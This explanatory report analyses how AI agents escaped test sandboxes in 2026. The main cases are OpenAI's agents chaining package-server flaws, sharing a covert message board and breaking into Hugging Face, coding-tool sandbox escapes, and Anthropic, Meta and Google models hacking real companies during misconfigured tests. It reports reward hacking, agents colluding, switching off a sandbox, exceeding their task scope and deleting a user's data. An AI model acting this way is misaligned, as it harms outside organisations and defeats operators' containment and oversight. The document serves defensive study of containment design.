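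On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw in how the server checked credentials. The flaw let them turn the shared credential, which had limited powers, into an administrator's. They created their own accounts and installed extensions that ran commands on the server. They kept this access until July 4, when their heavy activity made the server unavailable. Responders discovered the intrusion the next day, though an earlier alert had pointed to the test.

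OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt server online on July 6, stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

### Back on the internet

The repair kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. Three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed, but just after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached a public web page. OpenAI attributes the renewed access to a separate flaw in the same server that was also unknown at the time.

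JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) gives a more favorable account, in which OpenAI was running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event". JFrog doesn't say which event it counts as the first. If it means the intrusion that came to light on July 5, the system can only have been patched against the flaws known by then.

By the afternoon of July 8, the agents had a new message board on the server. They stored messages differently than before, and METR reports that the agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages.

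On July 9, one agent gained full control of the VM around its container, and later that night a second agent did the same independently. OpenAI does not say which weakness they used. The second agent then tried to reach the internet from the VM, but network rules blocked it, so it went through the package server instead.

Other agents had already been online for a day by then, so agents did not need to break out of the container to get online. The rules against direct internet connections held even against an agent that controlled the VM, and OpenAI reports no escape from the VM to its host in the events that led to Hugging Face. The outcome depended on the boundary between the sandbox and its supporting service.

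### The break-in at Hugging Face

Once online, agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. On July 10, one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes to the users' accounts, and posted them to the message board. On July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return some of its own files, which contained more credentials. Later that day, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

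Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose model was responsible. The disclosure describes a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software for processing uploads. The intruder then took control of a machine, collected credentials and moved into several clusters (groups of machines managed together) over a weekend. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

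The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with private test material. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. It cut off their access on July 13. The two companies didn't realise they were investigating the same incident until July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

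Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13. Fortune (2026) reports that most failed, but that together they gradually opened a path. The count starts before the break-in because it includes activity in a sandbox at a third company. OpenAI identifies that sandbox as a container run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. The agents got into it through an application that required no login, gained full control inside it, and used it as a base. Modal says its own isolation was not compromised, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents tried to break it.

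### Sharing between runs

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. An agent in a sealed run has to find every weakness in a chain itself, and whatever it learns is lost when the run ends. The message board let agents use what others had found, including in runs that had already ended.

METR estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used the board between July 8 and 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many came across the board while looking for ways to cheat. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its reasoning. They could tell that other agents were using the server because they could see traces of those agents' package downloads.

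A discovery could spread quickly among the agents. Early on July 11, the agent that found the 14 credentials also worked out how to make Hugging Face's server disclose files. After another agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds stopped what they were doing and began trying to get further in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time soon joined the attack.

The agents also divided up the work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and the agents that accepted its tasks often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator.

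Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chances on the test but could give the others useful information. Coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. A lone agent could not have done this, because it would have ended its run. METR is less sure how much the rest of the coordination helped. The agents sometimes got into conflicts, and some crashed their own machines.

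The board let the agents build on earlier attempts even though each run was temporary. The attack still took a lot of computing. JFrog puts the whole sequence at 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by the specialised chips that run AI models).

### Why the repair did not end the chain

The July repair fixed the flaw OpenAI knew about, but the package server was still between the agents and the internet, so the agents needed only one more flaw in it. Similarly, the agent in the made-up sandbox could use weakness C after the operator fixed B.

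Artifactory had many such flaws. JFrog's list of security advisories for it has 20 entries from December 2021 to January 2026 and 43 from July 27 to August 28, 2026. JFrog rated 18 of those 43 High or Critical. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points out that the notes for one July update credit OpenAI with finding eight of the flaws. The increase is partly because so many people, and presumably models, were looking for flaws. But most of the flaws must have existed before they were announced, and an operator who had installed every available update in June would still have had them.

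Rebuilding the server erased the old notes but did not undo the model's training. OpenAI says that it trained the research model while agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet through the package server. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task and sometimes received a reward for it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, also rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this experience probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model later.

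On July 19, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in a part of the package server that anyone could read without logging in. It included a stolen signing key, which they used to make themselves administrators again. The same day, agents exploited a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of one of the package server's containers and take over the machine running it. OpenAI treats the July 19 events separately because they played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

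Every version of the route relied on a server that all agents could use and that could reach the internet, so closing the route completely would have meant removing that server. OpenAI later removed the package server from this environment.

### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) for which no model has ever produced a correct answer. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

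Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The research model rarely gave up, so when a task had no legitimate solution, it had plenty of time to look for illegitimate ones.

METR agrees that impossible tasks led the agents to cheat. It cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That estimate can be higher than OpenAI's 22% without contradicting it, because an agent may get the right flag by a forbidden route.

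The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. METR concludes they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They hoped that records of other test runs at Hugging Face would show them how to pass that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so it would have accepted the flags the agents already had.

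METR's account better explains why agents that could already produce the flags went on to attack another company. In both accounts, the motive was a test score. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they reasoned that it would help the group.

The reduced safeguards probably made this behaviour much more common. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the software and instructions of its public products. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a released product would try to escape, but better evidence about the sandbox, which was supposed to contain a model whatever it tried to do.

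### Minor and serious links

The chain of weaknesses inside OpenAI's environment included both minor and serious ones, according to the ratings in JFrog's advisories. The minor ones scored Medium at most, and none of them was enough by itself to let an agent out.

| Weakness | What the agents gained | Rating | Minor or serious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential shared by many workloads | A common login to the package server | None | Minor |
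| Storage that agents could write to and read | A way to pass information between runs | None | Minor |
| Flaws that made the package server contact outside systems (May and July) | Internet access | Low to High for flaws of this kind | Serious |
| Flaw in how the package server checked credentials (June) | Administrator access to the server | High | Serious |
| Undisclosed weakness in the sandbox (July 9) | Full control of the surrounding VM | None published | Serious, but not needed |

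Some of these ratings depend on matching OpenAI's descriptions to JFrog's, because OpenAI's report identifies only one of the package server's flaws by its CVE number. At first, the public could not tell how many flaws there had been. The news article *Before the Hugging Face Breach* noted that OpenAI had mentioned a single zero-day and JFrog several, but OpenAI's later report also describes several.

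The June flaw is the clearest match, and JFrog rated it High. JFrog also rated High a flaw that matches the one agents used on July 13 to run code on the package server and steal its signing key. The agents used that flaw too late for it to have mattered much in the attack on Hugging Face.

The flaw that gave the agents internet access is harder to rate, because neither company says which one they used on July 8. In July and August, JFrog published six flaws that could make its server send requests it shouldn't, and rated one High, four Medium and one Low, so the agents may well have used one rated Medium. But these severity scores don't account for the server's position, which made the flaw serious here. In most companies, a flaw of this kind lets an attacker send some unwanted requests from a server that is already online. In OpenAI's environment, the server was the only thing between many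 of the agents and the internet, so the same flaw let them escape completely.

The one flaw OpenAI names, which JFrog rated Medium, shows the same problem. It let agents replace a trusted container image in the package server's storage with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement. If one had, the agent would have gained control of the machine it was supposed to attack in the test.

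The links in the chain at Hugging Face also varied in seriousness. Exposing user credentials was careless but ordinary, and those credentials didn't give access to the company's internal systems. The weaknesses in dataset processing were serious because they let a stranger's upload run code on the company's servers. After that, the agents relied largely on credentials they found on machines they had already taken over. These credentials had no severity score, and some gave very little access. One agent used a server's temporary credentials to look around but could not read the cluster's stored secrets. Other agents found credentials that gave them control of whole clusters.

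The case therefore only partly supports the claim that minor weaknesses can add up to an escape. The shared credential and the writable storage could not have given any agent internet access. Each escape required a flaw in the package server, and each flaw was enough by itself for an agent that could already use the server. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that the real failure was a shared component with network access that every agent could reach, and calls this "just bad design".

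Horatau is right about the design, but the agents still had to find unreported flaws, and the minor weaknesses helped them do it. The first attempt to get out through the package server, on May 8, failed. Agents succeeded by May 26 with the help of information that other agents had left on the server. By July, the same kind of sharing had turned many separate test runs into something close to a single continuous attack.

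The minor weaknesses were also the ones that OpenAI could have seen in advance. JFrog published its ratings for the June flaw and the first of the others on July 27, two weeks after the attack ended, so a policy of fixing High-rated flaws first would not have helped. In early May, an inspector could have found a credential that many workloads shared, storage that let separate runs exchange files, and a server that could reach both the agents and the internet, though none of these would have had a severity score.

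## Can an agent get out without breaking the sandbox?

The agents in OpenAI's test environment had to find flaws in a package server to reach the internet. Other agents in 2026 got out, or could have, while the isolation software worked as configured. In some cases, a program outside the sandbox trusted files that the agent had written. In others, the people running a test wrongly believed they had cut it off from the internet.

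### Files that outside programs trust

A coding agent on a developer's own computer can usually change files only in the project folder. Other programs on the computer also read that folder. A code editor, for example, loads the project's settings from it, and some settings name a program to run. The editor works outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions. If the agent writes such a setting, the editor may later run the agent's code on the host, even though the agent never changed a file outside the folder.

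In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of the security company Pillar reported seven ways to escape the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They sorted the findings into four kinds.

| Kind of failure | Findings | Tools affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program outside the sandbox runs project files or settings that the agent can write | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) | Cursor fixed its three; Google lowered the severity of its one |
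| The sandbox forbids a list of dangerous actions, and the list is incomplete | 1 | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity |
| The tool approves "safe" commands by name and ignores what the options make them do | 1 | Codex | OpenAI fixed it and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug |
| A powerful service outside the sandbox accepts requests from the agent | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |

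Two of these mistakes are old. Docker's developers abandoned a similar list of dangerous powers in 2014. The powerful service in the last row is Docker itself, and its exposed controls were already a well-known way to escape containers.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes the researchers as never touching the sandbox itself. That description fits the four findings about project files well, but fits the incomplete list less well because that gap was in the sandbox's own rules.

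Lampson's transitivity rule covers the programs that a confined program calls, so it needs a small extension to cover the project files. The agent can affect the editor without calling it, by writing a file that the editor reads, perhaps much later. An operator who lists only the services the agent can contact will therefore miss the editor. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking which programs on the host trust what the agent writes.

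Pillar sells a product that watches for these handovers, so it has a commercial reason to stress them, but the fixes from OpenAI and Cursor confirm that most of the findings were real. The researchers built the escapes themselves, so we can't tell from the findings how often an agent would look for one. CoSAI (2026), an industry group that publishes security guidance, cites a test by the company Ona in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was blocked by the sandbox, switched it off on its own initiative and carried on with its task.

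### How severe is an escape that needs a hijacked agent?

According to Cohen and colleagues, Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity ratings because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user, or get the user to trust a project containing hidden instructions for the agent.

This is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider who first has to hijack the agent. It is much less reasonable if the agent itself might look for a way out, as the agents at OpenAI did, because it is already inside and doesn't have to deceive anyone. So a flaw that deserves a low rating as a risk from outsiders can deserve a high one in a sandbox for capable models.

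OpenAI and Google rated different flaws under different rules, so OpenAI's high rating for the Codex flaw doesn't show that Google was wrong. But an operator can't tell from either rating whether a sandbox would contain a model that persistently tries to get out.

### Tests that were never sealed

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs and disclosed them on July 30. The search had missed a batch of transcripts, and in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

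All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testing company Irregular had built the exercises. The prompts described the exercises as offline, but they were connected to the internet, and neither company noticed at the time.

| Model | What went wrong with the exercise | What the model reached | How it ended |
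|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target and couldn't quit | A third party's system, including one person's data | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag in the intended target | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
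| Claude Mythos 5 | It settled on a plan that needed a public software registry | 15 outside machines and a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | One company's system, after scanning about 9,000 targets | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

The open connection differed between models. Opus 4.7's container was directly online. Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that gave it internet access, and the research model went through the machines it had been told to attack, which were online. Neither Mythos 5 nor the research model had to defeat a barrier built to contain it. The exercise asked them to break into machines and use what they found there, and some of what they found provided a route to the internet.

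Anthropic reports that the models in the July disclosure used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. Even so, Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. Mythos 5 published a malicious package that stayed on the public registry for up to an hour. The 15 machines that installed it probably all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database. Anthropic tried to contact the affected organisations in July, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything.

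Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Meta as saying that its model exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave it internet access. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and denied that it was a sandbox escape. The denial is fair as a description of the isolation software, since the misconfiguration had already allowed internet access, but the model still got out of the test environment.

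In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, also during tests by Irregular. The test was apparently misconfigured, and Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The model guessed passwords in one case and found publicly exposed credentials in the others, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google told the companies about the break-ins and changed its testing procedures.

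Three competing developers thus had the same kind of accident with the same supplier. For these tests, they all depended on how Irregular had set up the network, though each might have expected its own precautions to differ from its rivals'. Calculations that assume independent failures are invalid when failures share a cause like this.

### Anthropic's judgement of its models

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model through a test), because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now also attributes the incidents to the models' biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and their recklessness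 in pursuit of a narrow task.

The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly said a result was real in about 1% of cases. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might be dealing with real systems, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when told unambiguously that the server was real, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated registry to use.

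Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%. A firmer note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

The research model looked like the encouraging case in July because it stopped by itself. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in the other replays, but a different run could easily have gone further than the original.

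Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing, no coordination between them and no goal beyond the assigned task. It therefore considers these incidents severe cases of faults it already knew about. Anthropic was assessing its own models, however, and relied heavily on other models to classify the transcripts. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Newer models did better in simulated versions of these situations. In coding tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. In a recreated capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against putting much weight on the exact rates. The software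 that ran the scenarios tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models took these actions only after concluding, correctly, that the situation was fake.

A rate of about one in three is still far too high for a sandbox to depend on the model's restraint. Instructions don't fully solve the problem either. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 during replays that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of cases if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if it had taken three more steps since then.

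### Permitted connections

A common kind of sandbox lets an agent contact only a few approved services. According to CoSAI, whose account draws on the document Anthropic published with Mythos Preview, an early version of the model was in this kind of sandbox when it was asked to escape in the spring of 2026. It gained access to the internet at large and emailed a researcher. Understanding AI, however, described the sandbox as a container with no internet access.

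The model crossed the boundary between the sandbox and the internet, so the incident was an escape by the definition used here. But the model did not cross other boundaries that mattered more to Anthropic. The sandbox was on a separate computer from the one that held the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the model did not reach those weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic wrote that the incident "does not demonstrate the model fully escaping containment".

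*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, November 2026) reports a case in which nobody had asked the model to escape. An internal OpenAI research model was using a proxy, a server that relays the connections a sandbox allows. When the proxy failed, a person would normally have reported the fault and waited, but the model wrote its own network code and probed cloud services to try to reach the internet another way.

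Several of the year's incidents began with a breakdown of this sort. A persistent model that can't complete its task or stop spends its remaining time examining its surroundings. The Opus 4.6 version had lost its target and tried to abandon the exercise eight times, but another misconfiguration had broken the quit command. The research model's target had shut down on schedule. OpenAI's first message board started with an impossible spreadsheet task.

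An approved connection can also leak data when everything is running normally. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, describes a flaw that the security startup AIR found in Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product for running code in isolation. An agent could use the way servers check digital certificates to make an approved server pass data to a server outside the permitted list. The sandbox itself never contacted the forbidden server, so its records looked normal. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, though it couldn't rule this out, and said Vercel needed time to work out a fix.

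An agent can cause harm without making a forbidden connection. CoSAI describes a consumer agent, built on Claude, that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class for its user. The gym's booking system didn't check whose reservation it was. The agent had permission to use that system, so no isolation software could have distinguished the harmful request from a proper one. CoSAI treats this as a failure of authority rather than containment, to be fixed by limiting whose bookings an agent may change.

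### Chains or single mistakes?

The Pillar findings on project files are short chains, each made of two normal features that developers want. The first lets an agent write in the project folder, which gives it no access to the host unless a program outside the sandbox runs what it wrote. The second is an editor that runs a project's settings, which is fairly safe as long as trusted people write them. An inspector who looked at either feature alone would have nothing to report. These chains come closer than most to harmless parts adding up to an escape, although vendors recorded each chain as one flaw.

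All four can also be seen as one design mistake, drawing the boundary around the agent's process and leaving out the programs that use its files. Cursor made three fixes that each closed one path, but a new editor extension that reads another kind of file could open a fourth. Cohen and colleagues recommend running those programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible, and asking for the user's approval when an agent creates or changes anything that the host will run automatically. These rules would cover programs that nobody has thought of yet, but they would interrupt the user more often.

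The test incidents look much more like single mistakes. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, based on the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, that security basics still decide the outcome. This is hard to dispute for the misconfigured tests, because one correctly applied network rule would have kept the models in, even if systems outside had many weak passwords.

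Anthropic also lists precautions that it or Irregular could have taken: checking every path to the internet, watching the tests as they ran, reading the logs more thoroughly, and telling the models which systems were in scope. These omissions were missing layers of protection rather than a chain, because none of them made the next one usable. The false belief that the network was offline probably explains several of them. An operator who reads the incidents as a long series of failures might add more layers of the same kind, but the same belief could make those ineffective too. Before each run, testing whether the network is actually offline would be more useful.

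In these incidents, the chain of weaknesses came after the agent had left the sandbox. Mythos 5 got from a public registry to a company's database in several steps, each of which made the next possible. Most of the weaknesses it used belonged to organisations that had no part in the test. Anthropic could have prevented all of this by closing one connection, but once the model was online, neither Anthropic nor Irregular controlled any of the remaining links in the chain.

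Operators can also reduce the pressure on a model to look for a way out of the sandbox by giving it a working way to quit. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for ending the task and a promise of no penalty, the model used the command every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This would not stop a model that tried to leave for other reasons, and it cannot replace a network rule. But it is easy to provide, and the Opus 4.6 version had tried to quit before it broke into anything.

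## What makes a sandbox harder to escape by a chain?

An operator can remove weaknesses, stop an agent from using what it gains from one weakness to exploit the next, or leave little within reach of an agent that gets out. In the made-up sandbox with weaknesses A to E, fixing A blocks both routes, since both depend on it. Wiping the sandbox after the agent has exploited A takes away ability 1. If the sandbox runs on an empty machine with no network, an agent that completes the chain gains very little.

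### Removing links

The surest way to remove flaws from a sandbox is to remove the software that contains them. Firecracker, Amazon's microVM, has about 50,000 lines of code, which Agache and colleagues put at 96% fewer than QEMU. Two of the four flaws in Trail of Bits' last escape from an ordinary VM were in QEMU and its networking library. Firecracker uses neither, so the same chain would have failed against it even if the two kernel flaws had still been reachable. An agent might find other flaws to replace the missing two, but the one that attacked Firecracker only managed to freeze the host.

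Firecracker is also designed to contain an attacker who takes over Firecracker itself. A companion program, the jailer, restricts the Firecracker process on the host to a few files and 24 kinds of system call, so the attacker must exploit at least one more weakness to escape. gVisor's substitute kernel likewise adds a weakness that an attacker who goes through the kernel must exploit.

Operators can also remove unneeded features from ordinary software. Trail of Bits warns that even an innocuous feature, such as a display for the VM, gives an agent more code to exploit. Its tester had turned the display off, which made one of the flaws the agent found useless. But a feature's code can stay reachable after the feature is turned off, as the VENOM flaw in QEMU's floppy disk controller showed, so it is safer to build the program without the feature.

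Updates remove flaws that developers have already fixed. Trail of Bits now considers a Linux distribution with rapid updates a requirement, because older distributions take too long to adapt fixes to their own versions. The agent's two successful escapes used six flaws, three of which developers had fixed before the attack. Running the newest version of everything would have removed both flaws used in the first escape but only one of the four used in the second. Removing that one would still have stopped the second escape if the agent needed it and couldn't replace it.

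### What safer languages and proofs leave out

Many of the flaws in these chains are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, in which Amazon wrote Firecracker, prevent most of these errors. But programmers sometimes have to bypass this protection, for example to control hardware. Carlini and colleagues point out that Rust allows this in code marked "unsafe", and that Java and Python have similar exceptions.

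Mythos Preview found a flaw in one of these sections of a memory-safe VM program but could not turn it into a working exploit. The failure is mildly encouraging, but a stronger model, or one that had a second flaw to exploit, might succeed. Anthropic did not name the program in April because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw, so the finding can't be tied to a particular product. The memory-safe language still helps in such cases because reviewers can see which sections to check most carefully.

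Memory safety also doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. For example, runc is written in Go, another memory-safe language, but its three flaws of November 2025 still let an attacker direct it to the wrong file. Go can't check whether a file is the one the program was meant to use.

Formal verification can rule out many logical mistakes too. seL4 is a very small kernel, with roughly 10,000 lines of code. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that the code matches a mathematical description of what the kernel should do. Later proofs showed that, in a correctly configured system, the kernel prevents programs from reading or changing data without permission.

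The proofs behind these guarantees assume that the processor works as documented, and they don't cover timing leaks. They also apply only to particular versions of the kernel on particular hardware. Somebody still has to decide what each program may access, and the kernel will enforce that decision even if it's a bad one.

seL4 can be this small because it leaves out most of what an agent needs, including file storage and networking. An agent that needs ordinary Linux programs would have to run them in a Linux VM on top of seL4. If it found a flaw in Linux, it would control only that VM, and the kernel underneath would limit the damage from flaws in the simulated devices. This could make the boundary between the VM and the host much stronger. It would not have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet in July 2026, because they went through a package server that they had permission to use.

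### Keeping links from connecting

At Hugging Face, agents moved between machines largely by using credentials they found. A credential is much less useful in a chain if it works in only one place and expires soon. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents in August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the advice recommends giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. A proxy can also add the credential to each request, so that the agent never holds it. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, adds that operators should be able to revoke credentials quickly.

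Rashidi describes a design called PORTICO that cancels each permission even sooner, when the subtask that needed it ends. The agent then can't use a permission from an early step in a later one.

Separate credentials don't stop agents from sharing what they learn. Agents at OpenAI set up their second message board after the company had withdrawn the shared credential. A separate copy of the server for each run would have prevented this, since the runs would have shared no storage.

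Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long agents can operate and giving them a clean environment for each use. Heimdall, a sandbox sold by the security company Straiker, is designed to give every attempt a new virtual machine, storage volume, network identity and set of credentials, and to prepare and check the software before the attempt starts. This design isn't evidence that Heimdall withstands attack, but it shows how much an operator has to replace for each attempt to start fresh.

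Restarting an agent from nothing between runs makes a chain harder to complete. Suppose a sandbox has five layers, each of which fails to stop one attempt in ten. An agent that keeps its progress and has 50 attempts in a single run has a 57% chance of getting through all five layers. If the operator divides those attempts evenly among five runs that each start from nothing, the chance that any run succeeds falls to about 0.8%.

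An operator who runs enough agents loses this advantage. With about 425 runs of ten attempts each, there is a better than even chance that at least one agent escapes, and OpenAI's July test involved tens of thousands of agents. The calculation also assumes that agents learn nothing from earlier runs. But agents can pass on knowledge through notes on a shared server, and a model can learn during training to look for the same kind of weakness.

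A time limit needs revising often because newer models work faster. In the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, a 24-hour limit would have stopped most of GPT-6 Astra's runs but probably few of GPT-6.2 Astra's. It would also interrupt legitimate work that takes longer than a day.

### Network rules outside the sandbox

NVIDIA's red team considers limits on outgoing connections mandatory for agents, partly because an open connection can let an outside attacker into the sandbox, where they can study its defences and try to escape. An open connection can therefore be an early step in a chain as well as the way out.

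A machine that the agent can't control should enforce the limits. This is why OpenAI's rules against direct connections still held in July after an agent had taken over its VM. OpenAI has since added controls to stop agents' workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. Straiker follows the same principle in Heimdall, where the machine that runs the agent's code doesn't have final control over its own network isolation.

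The NCSC advises operators to block all connections by default and permit only the necessary ones. Research on lists of forbidden commands supports this approach. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 such lists from public code. An automated tool had a language model propose ways around the lists, then tested the proposals. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile. A list of permitted connections can also be too broad, but it still blocks destinations that nobody thought of.

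Where a fixed list is too crude, the NCSC suggests a proxy designed for the specific service that sends anything outside the agreed limits to a person for approval. The sandbox then also depends on the proxy, so the operator has to protect the proxy like the other parts.

### Limiting what an escape reaches

An operator can also assume that a chain will succeed and plan to limit the damage. The NCSC uses "blast radius" to mean everything an agent could damage if it malfunctioned or were hijacked, including passwords, keys and logged-in sessions as well as machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency recommends separating the machines that run the agent's code from those that run the model and from supporting services. An agent that takes over the machines running its code then has no immediate access to the rest.

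For compute, the NCSC describes a scale from an agent sharing a machine with other work, with no isolation, to an agent on dedicated hardware. An agent that escapes to a dedicated host finds nobody else's data there, although the escape itself is no less likely. The NCSC's earlier recommendation of a VM as the minimum implies that it considers a container alone too weak a boundary.

The network scale has four levels, from unrestricted access at the lowest to no external network access and a locally run model at the highest. The model has to run locally because an agent that depends on a cloud model always needs some outside connection, even if only for commands and results. For especially risky work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded beforehand the most robust choice.

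Physical disconnection protects outside systems however many flaws the agent finds inside. An agent could break out of its container, its VM and the host, and still have no path to another company's servers. But it could damage other machines on the same isolated network, and people have to carry files in and results out, which can let mistakes or malicious code through. The operator also has to confirm that the environment is disconnected, since everyone involved in Anthropic's four incidents mistakenly believed that it was.

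Indirect connections are harder to see. In May 2026, agents at OpenAI used the service meant for reading web pages to make changes on Hugging Face's site. They created a small relay there and sent further requests through it, though OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. A service that passes requests to live websites is an internet connection, even if it is meant only for reading. A service that can only return pages stored earlier is much safer.

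How far an escaped agent can reach also depends on how long it keeps running. The NCSC says operators must always be able to stop an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as ending the program. Under the Australian guidance, operators should test their shutdown procedures in advance.

### OpenAI's changes after July

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced changes of all three kinds. High-risk or untrusted code from models must now run in VMs, behind two layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the wider group of machines. OpenAI removed the package server from the environment and says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. Technical controls block high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system, though these workloads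 may use a cached internet service where a task requires it.

The VM requirement alone would have changed little, because the agents in July already worked in containers inside VMs. Removing the package server closed the escape route they had used repeatedly. The second network layer helps if it works differently from the first, but a mistaken belief about which services are safe could affect both.

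These upgrades were not enough. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents got out of a secure sandbox again in September and that OpenAI stopped training for the second time.

OpenAI went further in October. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" for training and evaluation, with several layers of isolation around it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the company's most advanced models now train on a stored copy of the web. When OpenAI's red-team agents tested the design, they still escaped hardened VMs and found new paths to the internet. The company says it resumed training with stronger defences.

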